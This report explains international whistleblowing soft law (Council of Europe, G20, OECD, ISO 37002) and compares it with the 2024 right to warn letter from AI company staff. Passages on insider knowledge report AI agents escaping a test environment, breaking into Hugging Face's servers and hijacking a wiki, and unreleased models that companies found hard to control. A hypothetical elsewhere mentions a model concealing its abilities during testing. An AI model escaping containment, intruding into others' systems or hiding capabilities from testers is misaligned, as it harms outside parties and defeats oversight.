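# International soft law on whistleblowing and its use for AI developers

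## What whistleblowing standards are for and why AI companies raise the question

Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing that one came across at work. A whistleblower might tell a manager, a regulator or a newspaper about fraud, an unsafe product, environmental damage or another breach of the law. Many countries have statutes that protect people who do this. A smaller body of international standards covers how employers and governments should receive reports and protect the people who make them. Lawyers call these standards soft law because they create no legal duties. The main ones come from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of most European states, separate from the European Union), the G20 group of large economies, the OECD and the standards body ISO.

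Whistleblowing became an issue for AI companies in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to let staff warn of dangers without punishment. The international standards already contained, in substance, much of what they wanted.

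### The basic terms

The most useful definitions are at the start of the Council of Europe's Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7 ("the Recommendation"), a set of 29 principles that the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted in April 2014. The Council published the text with an official commentary in *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014).

The Recommendation defines a whistleblower as anyone in the public or private sector who learns of "a threat or harm to the public interest" through a work-based relationship and reports it or makes it public. A threat is enough, so the definition applies even if nobody has broken a law or been hurt yet. The drafters also chose "work-based relationship" over "employee" because, they reasoned, a person's actual work gives them privileged knowledge, whatever their contract says.

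Reporting means passing the information to someone inside the organisation or to an outside authority, such as a regulator or the police. Public disclosure, which the Recommendation simply calls "disclosure", means making the information public, for example through a journalist or a member of parliament. The Council uses "whistleblower" more broadly than ordinary speech does, where the word usually means someone who went to the press. Under the Council's usage, an engineer who tells a manager that a colleague skipped a safety test is already a whistleblower. Asking a lawyer what to do about the skipped test does not yet count as reporting.

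A message to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents at AI companies, is harder to classify. METR is not a public authority, and telling it something is not obviously the same as telling the public. The Council's commentary lists public interest groups among the usual recipients of public disclosures, so the message is probably a public disclosure, unless the company itself brought METR in and the employee's job was to answer its questions. People have already lost jobs in a dispute of this kind, as described below.

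Retaliation is any harm done to someone because they made a report or disclosure. The Council of Europe gives dismissal, suspension, demotion, punitive transfers, wage cuts and harassment as examples. Retaliation can be passive, as when a manager refuses someone training or a promotion, or indirect, as when an employer targets a relative. At an AI company, it can also mean losing shares. The causal link between the report and the harm becomes harder to establish as time passes.

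Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows who the reporter is and keeps it secret, is different from anonymous reporting, in which the recipient does not know. The Recommendation entitles reporters to confidentiality, but its drafters were less favourable to anonymity because recipients tend to distrust unsigned allegations and have difficulty investigating them.

### The problem behind the standards

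People at work are often the first to know that something is wrong. The Council of Europe points to disasters where staff turned out to have known of the problem beforehand. Some had been too frightened to speak up, and others had not known whom to tell, particularly outside the workplace. In some cases staff had spoken up early enough to prevent the damage, but their employers had ignored them.

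The Recommendation addresses each of these separate failures: it includes a ban on retaliation to address fear, clear channels for people who don't know where to report, and prompt investigation, with feedback to the whistleblower, so that reports are not ignored. Protection from retaliation is therefore only part of its purpose. *Protecting Whistleblowers*, a Council of Europe leaflet on the Recommendation, describes the belief that nothing will be done as a potentially stronger reason for silence than fear. If that is right, a company could promise whistleblowers complete protection and still receive no reports, because its staff have seen earlier ones ignored.

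*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation. The cases are famous and mostly American, and nearly all the whistleblowers gave their names, so the rate of retaliation may be quite different for an ordinary person who mentions a concern to a manager. The sample also leaves out people who noticed a problem and kept quiet, whom the standards are chiefly meant to reach.

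Staff at AI companies have the usual reasons to stay silent and a few that are stronger than usual. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses staff who censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. They may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, and when everyone at the company gains from a model's release or a rise in the company's value, reporting a problem could reduce their colleagues' rewards as well as their own. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

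### What soft law can and cannot do

Where a statute forbids employers to dismiss whistleblowers, a dismissed whistleblower can sue and a judge can order a remedy. Soft law creates no such right, so an engineer cannot sue an employer for ignoring the Recommendation. The Council of Europe wrote it for governments, phrased its principles with "should", and left each state free to "apply or modify them" to suit its legal system.

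The Council of Europe nevertheless says its recommendations have "strong persuasive value", and this persuasion works in some fairly concrete ways.

Lawmakers copy soft law, and the Recommendation was written largely for that purpose, as a drafting guide for governments that are writing or revising a whistleblower law. It also drew on earlier soft law. In 2010 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which cannot legislate, set out guiding principles in a resolution and urged the Committee of Ministers to draw up guidelines along the same lines. The ministers did so four years later, and also took note of a compendium that the OECD had prepared for the G20. In 2019 the European Union's legislators, who can bind their member states, wrote in the preamble to their whistleblower directive that they had drawn on the Recommendation.

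Courts cite soft law when they interpret binding treaties. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Romania had violated a whistleblower's freedom of expression. In such cases the Court weighs, among other things, whether the disclosed information was authentic. According to the Council of Europe, the judges assessed this with the Assembly's 2010 resolution in mind, along with the need to protect people who had "reasonable grounds" to believe that what they disclosed was true. The judgment still rested on a binding treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but the resolution helped the judges determine what the treaty required in a situation its text does not mention. The Court's judgments have also influenced soft law. *Committee of Ministers* (McGonagle, 2014) places the Recommendation in a line that includes the Court's earlier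 whistleblowing cases.

A company can also adopt a standard, or parts of one, as its own policy. ISO 37002 is guidance for organisations that want to do this. Some AI companies already make similar promises in their safety frameworks, which are the rules they publish on testing their models for dangers and what they will do about them. Under Microsoft's framework, employees may report concerns about the framework and how the company carries it out, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation.

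Finally, outsiders can use a standard to judge companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a "strong speak-up culture" among its scoring criteria. Microsoft's framework scored 75% on this criterion because of the promise just described. The score is based on a written promise, so it is little evidence of what happens to a Microsoft engineer who uses the channel. The evaluators also had to decide for themselves what counts as a good mechanism. An international standard would give them more to check and make it harder for a company to complain that its critics had made up the test.

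*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) is a commentary on how little a promise may be worth without such protections. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would, among other things, work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. Koch is not a neutral source, since his job is helping AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI gives a different account of the firings. But it is hard to dispute that a dismissed employee cannot enforce a purely moral obligation in court.

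### What people inside AI developers know

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff know things that matter to the public and that the public mostly cannot find out. The right to warn letter lists what a model can and cannot do, whether the company's protective measures are adequate, and how large the risks of different kinds of harm are. In practice, this means test results, including unpublished ones, and first-hand experience of which safeguards work.

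AI companies also have models that nobody outside has seen. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models far more powerful than the public ones, which the companies had found hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. A regulator who examined only the products on sale would learn none of this. The employees who spoke to Mills were making what the Recommendation calls a public disclosure.

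Incidents at OpenAI also raise the question of whistleblowing standards. In July 2026 a group of the company's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other intrusions came to light over the following months. In one, the agents hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. It gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in, but it chose whom to admit and for how long, and critics thought the access too short.

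Insiders can still be wrong. The Council of Europe observes that people who raise concerns rarely know the full picture, and at an AI developer the concern is often a forecast. An accountant who finds a forged invoice can produce it as evidence, but a researcher who thinks the next model will evade its safeguards has some test results and a judgement about what they mean, and a colleague may interpret the same results differently.

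The other difficulty is legal, because much of what worries these people is danger to the public that breaks no law now in force. The signatories of the right to warn letter objected that whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" when many of the risks they had in mind were "not yet regulated". Sayidali and colleagues consider what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. Breaking into another company's servers may well be a crime, but having a test environment that an engineer considers too weak is not in itself a crime. They find it unclear whether American law would have protected the warning. No single federal statute covers whistleblowers, protection for private-sector workers generally depends on particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of broken laws. California's newer AI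 statute covers warnings of danger only above a catastrophic threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries.

Congress may change this. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties called for new AI rules in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Several bills were already circulating or being prepared. For now, the soft law is broader than the statutes in one respect, because the Recommendation covers threats to the public interest even when they are legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats whistleblowers as a way to find systemic risks as well as misconduct.

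ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, of violating clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak replied that the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Outsiders do not know enough about what the three shared, and with whom, to say whether they were whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety group, and doubted that one should. A good reporting arrangement would have settled in advance whom the researchers could talk to, and about what.

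### The decisions to make

People who draft or judge a whistleblowing arrangement for an AI developer face much the same decisions. These are easier to make in this order because the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Which standard to start from. Some are for governments and some for companies, and a clause written for a parliament needs rewording before a company can use it.
2. What people may report: only broken laws, or also broken company promises and lawful risks.
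3. Whom to protect, and from what. Contractors and former staff are the obvious hard cases, and so are shares that an employee has already earned.
4. Who receives a report inside the company, and what that person must then do with it.
5. When someone may go outside, and whether "outside" means a regulator, a body like METR or the press.
6. What makes the promise binding, so that the company cannot drop it the first time it becomes inconvenient.
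7. How to tell whether the result works, given that an unused channel may mean that all is well or that nobody trusts it.

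## Choosing a standard: what each one is, whom it addresses and what force it has

The main international whistleblowing standards predate the right to warn letter and were written mostly with corruption, unsafe workplaces and corporate misconduct in mind. Anyone drafting rules for an AI developer therefore has to borrow from them. The Recommendation, the G20 Principles and an OECD recommendation on foreign bribery address governments, while the OECD Guidelines and ISO 37002 address companies and other organisations.

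Whom a standard addresses affects whether its clauses can be copied directly. Principle 15 of the Recommendation reads, "Employers should be encouraged to put in place internal reporting procedures." A legislator can use that wording, but a company that copied it into its own policy would be encouraging itself to set up procedures instead of committing to do so.

### The Council of Europe Recommendation

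After the Parliamentary Assembly's request in 2010, the Council's committee on legal co-operation commissioned a study of whether a common text was feasible. Stephenson and Levi delivered it in 2012. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, they found that few member states had comprehensive laws, meaning ones that protected people in every sector and covered serious risk as well as wrongdoing. The commentary adds that even countries with some protection put few resources into ensuring regulators handled reports properly. In May 2013 the committee brought employers, regulators, judges, unions, media representatives and whistleblowers to Strasbourg to discuss an early draft, which it then revised. The Committee of Ministers adopted the result on 30 April 2014.

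The ministers' core recommendation is that member states have "a normative, institutional and judicial framework" to protect whistleblowers. This means a state needs rules, public bodies that receive reports and act on them, and courts that can remedy retaliation. The 29 principles give the details under eight headings, starting with what people may report and who counts as a whistleblower, then covering channels, confidentiality and follow-up, and ending with retaliation, advice and review. The Council takes no position on whether a state should pass a single whistleblower law or spread the rules over several. It also accepts collective labour agreements as a way to put the principles into effect.

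Most of the principles are only a sentence or two long, so anyone drafting rules from them will also need the explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for particular wording. For example, states are to "facilitate" reports, and the word "promote" was deliberately avoided, because the aim was to make reporting easier. The memorandum also lists the kinds of rule that a state might check for obstacles to reporting, from criminal defamation to employment contracts, codes of conduct and disciplinary procedures. It leaves employers to review their own codes, which is probably the most useful task in the document for a company. An AI developer could review its contracts and policies for such obstacles without waiting for a government to act.

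Otherwise the Recommendation contains little for companies beyond a few principles on handling reports and one that suggests consulting workers before setting up a procedure.

Its reach is also limited geographically, because the ministers addressed it to member states of the Council of Europe. These include the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs. American legislators could still copy the text.

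Principle 29 leaves periodic assessment to the national authorities, so each government assesses itself. The principle sets no timetable and creates no outside inspectors. Members of the Parliamentary Assembly have since called for a binding convention on whistleblowers, but the Council's governments have stayed with the Recommendation. The Committee of Ministers later described the Recommendation as a "major international advance" and pointed to a guide for governments that the Council of Europe published in 2016. The Council does have binding treaties on corruption, and its Civil Law Convention on Corruption includes an article on employees who report it. That article does not help a safety researcher who has no corruption to report.

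### Article 33 and the G20 Principles

The worldwide treaty law on whistleblowing is just as narrow. Under Article 33 of the United Nations Convention against Corruption, each state that has joined "shall consider incorporating into its domestic legal system appropriate measures" to protect people who report. The G20 (2019) quoted the article in full when its members endorsed their twelve principles in Osaka.

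The word "shall" in Article 33 creates a legal duty, but only to consider protecting whistleblowers. A state that seriously considers doing so and decides against it has arguably complied. The person must report in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and the report must go to the competent authorities and concern offences established under the convention, which means corruption. But the article covers "any person" and requires no link to the person's work.

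Article 33 would cover an engineer who tells prosecutors that an AI company bribed an official to get a power connection for a data centre. It would not cover a report to a regulator that the company's new model conceals its abilities during testing, unless someone had also committed a corruption offence.

The G20 Principles grew out of the same concern with corruption. G20 leaders put whistleblower protection on their agenda at the 2010 Seoul summit. In 2011 their anti-corruption working group asked the OECD for a study of existing laws, with best practices and guiding principles for legislation. Japan made the subject a priority during its 2019 presidency. The G20 says the resulting principles complement its members' anti-corruption commitments. It treats "whistleblower" as equivalent to "reporting persons" in Article 33, and the principles define the term further.

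The twelve principles stand on what the G20 calls five pillars:

- the legal framework (Principle 1)
- the scope of protected disclosures, including who may make them (Principles 2 and 3)
- the procedure, with channels and confidentiality (Principles 4 and 5)
- remedies and protection against retaliation (Principles 6 to 9)
- enforcement and evaluation (Principles 10 to 12)

The G20 text uses "disclosure" for reports of every kind, including those that stay inside an organisation, whereas the Council of Europe's text uses it only for making information public. A drafter who takes one clause from each may write a policy that protects "disclosures" in two different senses.

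The G20 offers its principles as guidance to those who run protection frameworks in the public sector and, "as appropriate", the private sector, so private companies are a secondary audience. Two of the principles concern companies more directly: countries should encourage organisations to set up protections, and organisations "are advised" to create internal channels with enough independence to investigate. Another footnote may be more useful to someone drafting a company policy. It reproduces a principle that the G20 adopted in 2015 specifically for business, which calls for accessible reporting mechanisms and protection for employees and others who report breaches of the law or "violations of the business's policies and procedures". An AI developer's safety framework could well count as such a policy.

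Follow-up on the G20 principles is weak, because no other government checks whether a country applies them. Principle 11 encourages countries to review their frameworks periodically and suggests that they might collect data and report on it. The G20 also planned to add a menu of optional good practices.

### The OECD recommendation on foreign bribery

Other governments visit a country to check whether it follows the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2009). The OECD revised the recommendation thoroughly in November 2021 and added a section on protecting whistleblowers. The recommendation is soft law, but it is tied to a binding treaty, the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. A country that joins the convention must also adhere to the recommendation.

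A working group of all the member countries monitors both texts. Examiners from other countries in the group evaluate each country in successive phases. According to the OECD, the campaign group Transparency International has called this the "gold standard" of monitoring. The working group must also report to the OECD's governing council every five years on how members have carried out the revised recommendation, so the first report is due around November 2026.

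The wording is firmer than the G20's. Members are to "ensure" confidentiality, remedies and competent authorities with enough resources to investigate complaints of retaliation. But these provisions cover only people who report the bribery of foreign public officials and related offences. Although this is the best monitored of these standards, it has the narrowest subject and excludes most of what worries AI safety staff.

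Legislators can still take its clauses and broaden the subject matter they cover. If governments ever agreed a treaty on AI, they could also copy the arrangement, which has a binding core, a more detailed recommendation attached to it, and rounds of visits by examiners from other countries.

### "Should", "should consider" and "may consider"

The differences in wording between these texts are easy to miss until the texts are applied to the same case. For example, a company might dismiss a researcher three weeks after the researcher makes a report and maintain that the two events are unrelated. Someone then has to prove the motive for the dismissal, and the researcher needs an income while the court decides.

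The Council of Europe holds that once the researcher has given reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation, it "should be for the employer to establish" that the motive was not retaliatory. The G20 says countries "should consider" mechanisms that allocate the burden of proof "in a proportionate way". A government that considered such mechanisms and rejected them would therefore meet the G20's standard but not the Council's. Under the OECD's bribery text, members are to shift the burden to whoever is alleged to have retaliated.

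Interim relief is help for the whistleblower until the case ends, which can mean reinstatement or continued pay. The Council says it "should be available", particularly to people who have lost their jobs. The OECD includes it among the remedies that members are to "ensure". The G20 uses its weakest language here, saying only that countries "may consider" interim protection, so a government that never considers it still complies.

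The G20 Principles use about seven different verb phrases, including "should endeavour to", "could consider" and "are encouraged to". The softer ones tend to apply to the points that would burden governments or employers most. For instance, the G20 uses a plain "should" for protection from retaliation, but "should consider" for effective remedies and for sanctions against those who retaliate. This is probably because twenty governments with very different legal systems had to agree on every line.

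None of these verbs belongs in a company policy. A developer that writes that it "should consider" protecting staff has not promised to protect them. If it intends to, it should write that it "will".

### Whether governments follow the standards

Many governments have passed whistleblower laws since these standards appeared, though it is hard to say how much the standards contributed. In 2019 a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly, in a report written by Waserman, listed 21 of the Council of Europe's then 47 member states as having legislated since the Assembly first took up the subject. The text describes these laws as protecting whistleblowers "either generally or at least in certain fields", so some may cover only groups such as civil servants or bank employees.

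The list also includes countries that legislated without prompting, such as the United Kingdom, which has had a general whistleblower law since 1998. The Recommendation's influence is even harder to judge after 2019, because the European Union's directive obliged member states to legislate, and a law that a government had to pass anyway is poor evidence that a recommendation influenced it. The Recommendation still deserves some indirect credit, since the directive drew on it.

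The Council looked at the results more closely in 2021 and 2022, in an evaluation prepared by Anna Myers. The Council of Europe's *World Whistleblower Day 2022* (2022) describes it as one of a series of regular reviews. The evaluation records good practices and progress, compares national laws with the EU directive, and proposes reforms to both the laws and the European standards. Its evidence came largely from a questionnaire that 23 states, about half of the membership, answered. Governments described their own systems, and those with little to show had less reason to reply, so the real position is probably worse than the answers suggest.

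Outside Europe, the best evidence comes from the G20 itself. Nine years after the Seoul summit, it acknowledged in the preamble to its principles that some jurisdictions had legislated but "many have little or no form of protection". That statement did not distinguish between G20 members and other countries.

Passing a law may also change little in practice. Bulgaria adopted one in 2023. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Corruption watchdog flags limited whistleblower protection progress* reports that two years later the Council's anti-corruption monitors, GRECO, still judged that the country had only partly carried out their recommendation on whistleblowers. They pointed to gaps in training and in how the law worked within law enforcement, and warned that the framework risked making protection "ineffective in practice". GRECO was examining ministers' offices and the police, so its findings don't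 show how Bulgarian companies behave. But the case does show why the existence of a document is not enough to judge a country or a company by. It also shows why outside monitors are useful, since a government reviewing itself under Principle 29 might well have looked no further than the new law.

### The OECD Guidelines and the National Contact Points

A company that wants a standard governments have addressed to it should use the OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023). The Guidelines date from 1976 and cover subjects ranging from tax to human rights. Two paragraphs in the chapter on general policies deal with whistleblowing. In the first, governments ask companies not to retaliate against workers who report, in good faith, practices that break the law, the Guidelines or the company's own policies. In the second, they extend this protection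 to anyone who investigates or raises concerns about harm from the company's operations, products or services, and ask companies to stop their business partners from retaliating too.

The OECD deliberately defines multinationals loosely, and it expects the same of purely domestic firms. The definition clearly covers a frontier AI developer with offices in several countries. The governments that have signed up, called adherents, make the recommendations to companies operating "in or from" their territories. The United States was among the original adherents in 1976.

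For companies, following the Guidelines is voluntary and no court will enforce them. For governments one part is compulsory. Each adherent has to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and deals with complaints about particular companies. It may be a single senior official, a committee of several ministries, or a body that includes unions, business and independent experts. The complaint procedure goes roughly like this:

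1. A union, a campaign group or another interested party brings a complaint, which the OECD calls a "specific instance". If it touches several countries, their contact points agree on which of them will lead.
2. The lead contact point consults both sides and makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve a closer look. If it decides that they do not, it publishes a statement with its reasons and the case ends there.
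3. If they do, it offers its "good offices", meaning help in reaching a settlement. This can include mediation, provided that both sides agree to it. The contact point may also ask experts, public authorities or its counterparts abroad for advice.
4. It publishes a final statement. When the parties have settled, the statement gives the terms only if they consent. When they have not, or when the company has refused to take part, the contact point sets out the issues and explains why they merited examination, with recommendations where relevant. Where national law and its own procedures allow, it may add whether it thinks the company observed the Guidelines.
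5. Where it makes sense, the contact point later checks whether the company has done what it agreed to or what the statement recommended.

The contact point cannot order an AI developer to rehire anyone, pay damages or take part in the process, which may disappoint someone who has just lost a job there. It can publish, under a government's name, an account of a complaint that the company would have preferred to keep quiet. That may matter to a developer that is trying to persuade governments to trust it. It would matter less to a company that has already decided to wait for the criticism to pass.

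Anyone considering a complaint should know that, during the proceedings and afterwards, a party may not publish facts and arguments shared by the other side unless that side agrees, the material is already public or national law requires otherwise. So if a developer produced unpublished test results in mediation, the complainant could not give them to a newspaper. A party can also ask the contact point to withhold sensitive information from its opponent. Contact points should take what steps they can against reprisals, which might mean alerting the authorities.

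Contact points vary in quality, as the OECD's arrangements imply. Governments must submit them to periodic peer reviews. The OECD's advisory bodies for business and unions, and a network of campaign groups called OECD Watch, can formally complain that a contact point has mishandled a case. The OECD committee that hears these complaints can correct a contact point's interpretation of the Guidelines, but it does not reach conclusions about individual companies, so no body above the contact point will rule on whether the developer was in the wrong.

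### ISO 37002

The Guidelines cover what a company should not do to people who report, but contain almost nothing on how to run a reporting system. ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), is entirely about running one.

ISO's technical committee on the governance of organisations prepared this text. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, so governments did not negotiate it. Wim Vandekerckhove convened the working group, according to CIR Magazine's *ISO publishes whistleblowing standard*, and the British member, BSI, says it led the development. ISO lists dozens of outside organisations with formal links to the committee, including the OECD, Transparency International, the European Trade Union Confederation, and bodies of directors, accountants and investigators.

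The standard is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It is based on three principles (trust, impartiality and protection) and covers four steps in handling a report, from receiving and assessing it to addressing it and concluding the case. It also includes the elements common to all ISO management standards: leadership, planning, resources, internal audit, management review and continual improvement. Companies that already run ISO systems for information security or quality can therefore fit the whistleblowing part into what they have. The text explicitly allows organisations to adapt it to their size and to the law where they operate.

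ISO 37002 is a Type B management system standard. According to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, Type B standards contain only recommendations, and nobody can be certified against them. Type A standards contain requirements, so an auditor can check whether an organisation meets them, and the organisation can then be certified.

ISO's standard for AI management systems, by contrast, is Type A. An AI developer can therefore obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI, but there is no equivalent for whistleblowing. A developer that called itself "ISO 37002 certified" would be claiming something that ISO rules out. It could not accurately claim to "conform" either, because ISO 37002 contains no requirements. It could say that it has used the guidance, but a sceptical reader should then ask which parts. An outside reviewer can still compare the company's practice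 with each recommendation, but the result is a judgement whose value depends on who made it and what they were able to see.

ISO reviews every standard at least once every five years. According to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review*, it sends all its members a ballot on whether their country uses the standard, whether it has adopted it nationally or in regulations, and whether the text is technically sound. The review of ISO 37002 fell due in 2026, and in its monthly update for August, ISO (2026) listed the 2021 edition among the standards confirmed for another five years. In the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, ISS's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) dates the decision to 30 July and gives the stage as 90.93, the code for a confirmed standard (90.92 is the code for one due for revision).

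A drafter can therefore rely on the 2021 text staying the same for a while. But the text predates the public argument about warnings from inside AI companies, and it could remain unchanged until 2031 unless the committee reopens it early. The committee exchanges documents with ISO's committee on AI, which gives the two a way to raise the subject.

Some countries have adopted ISO 37002 as a national standard, though this does not make it law. Standards Australia's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2023), for example, adopts it word for word. Standards bodies sell the text, whereas anyone can read the Recommendation, the G20 Principles and the OECD Guidelines for free. A developer that builds its system on ISO 37002 should therefore write out for its staff what it has taken from the standard, so that they don't have to buy a copy to find out what their employer has committed to.

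### Where to start

The Recommendation is the easy choice for a government. The G20 Principles are less detailed and more tentatively worded, although a government outside Europe that has endorsed them may find them politically easier to cite.

A company would do better to use both ISO 37002 and the Guidelines than to choose between them. ISO 37002 is more detailed, while the Guidelines have more authority, since in them governments state briefly and clearly that they expect the company not to retaliate.

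The Guidelines are the best starting point for outside assessors, because companies will find it hard to dispute a standard that governments addressed to them.

| Who is asking | Start from | Why | What to add or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government drafting or revising a law | The Recommendation | It has the widest coverage and a commentary that explains each choice | Turn "should" into legal duties. Borrow the firmer clauses on proof and remedies from the OECD's bribery text, and provide for outside review |
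| An AI developer writing its own policy | ISO 37002 | It is the only one that describes a working system | Write "will" for "should". Add the Guidelines' rule against reprisals, and publish which parts of ISO 37002 the company has adopted |
| An outside assessor judging a developer | The OECD Guidelines | Governments address them to companies, and a complaint procedure goes with them | Use ISO 37002 for detailed questions about process. Give no credit for a claimed ISO 37002 certificate |

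## What the 2024 right to warn letter asked for and how it compares with the standards

The right to warn letter is about two pages long and contains four demands. It is addressed to AI companies, so a company could adopt its wording almost unchanged. The Recommendation, which governments wrote for governments, is the closest match in substance.

### Who signed it and why

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

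*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in Berlin, traces the letter to Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024 and the dispute that followed over the company's exit agreements. Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free.

The signatories argued that AI companies have information the public lacks, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. They did not trust all of the companies to volunteer it, given their "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they doubted that unusual corporate structures would change this. Until governments supervise the companies properly, they argued, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies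 to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let staff complain only to the company that may be causing the problem, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, said that OpenAI's safety framework was thorough, but that commercial pressure might leave the teams who carried it out too little time to do the work. He said an employee who saw that happen would have nobody to tell except OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and other statements in his blog post *OpenAI #8*.

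The signatories presented their requests as a remedy for missing regulation. The Council of Europe takes a different view, noting in its commentary that regulators themselves need information from insiders to do their job. If that is right, AI staff will still need a right to warn after governments begin to regulate their employers.

### The four demands

The signatories asked each company to commit to the following:

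1. It will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid people to criticise or "disparage" it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it punish such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit", which in practice mainly means shares that someone has already earned.
2. It will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators, and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
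3. It will support "a culture of open criticism". Current and former employees may raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation of that kind, provided that they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against staff, past or present, who make confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed".

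In their fourth demand, the signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should first use an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

A company could therefore avoid most of what it dislikes in the fourth demand by meeting the second. Mowshowitz, citing two signatories, William Saunders and Ziegler, says this was the purpose, because companies would be unlikely to build a proper process unless they faced consequences for not having one.

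The signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed. If an engineer reports a danger and the board disagrees after careful consideration, the engineer may well think the process has failed, while the board will think it has worked. Anyone who turns the fourth demand into a policy has to settle this.

### What the signatories cited

The letter names no national or international whistleblowing standard, either in the text on its website or in the nine notes in the PDF version. Three of the notes quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the dangers of AI. Another three quote the American government, the British government and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a 2023 summit at which 29 countries were represented. The rest quote open statements by researchers and campaigners. The Bletchley Declaration is international soft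 law, but the signatories used it, like the other sources, as evidence that AI is risky.

The statements that Kokotajlo, Nanda and Hilton made when the letter came out do not mention international standards either. Hilton came closest, by pointing employees to two practical resources for whistleblowers, the Signals Network and the Tech Worker Handbook. Most of what followed also took place in the United States, where OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 and Saunders testified to the Senate that September. The letter probably resembles the standards because its signatories faced the same problems as the people who wrote the standards, not because the signatories borrowed from them.

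The signatories missed a useful argument for their first demand. In 2019 the G20, which includes both the United States and the United Kingdom, agreed that countries should ensure that non-disclosure and severance agreements do not stop whistleblowers from making protected disclosures. This principle would not have settled the matter, because the G20 was mainly concerned with corruption. But the signatories could have said that the companies' home governments had already endorsed their demand for other industries.

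### How the demands compare

| Demand | Closest principles | Compared with the standards | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on criticism, no loss of vested benefits | Recommendation 11 and 21; G20 4 and 6 | Less, with one exception | The standards cover any contract term that would prevent a report, and every form of retaliation. But the signatories also wanted companies to stop writing such clauses, while Principle 11 only stops employers from relying on them |
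| 2. A verifiably anonymous process | Recommendation 18; G20 5 | More | The Recommendation offers confidentiality. The G20 suggests only that countries could consider supporting anonymous reports |
| 3. Open criticism, inside and outside | Recommendation 12 and 14 | About the same | Both include the employer, regulators and the public. The signatories added an independent expert body and an explicit condition about trade secrets |
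| 4. No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | Recommendation 14, 21 and 24 | Less once an adequate process exists, more until then | The Recommendation sets no fixed order of channels, but it protects mistaken people only if they had reasonable grounds |

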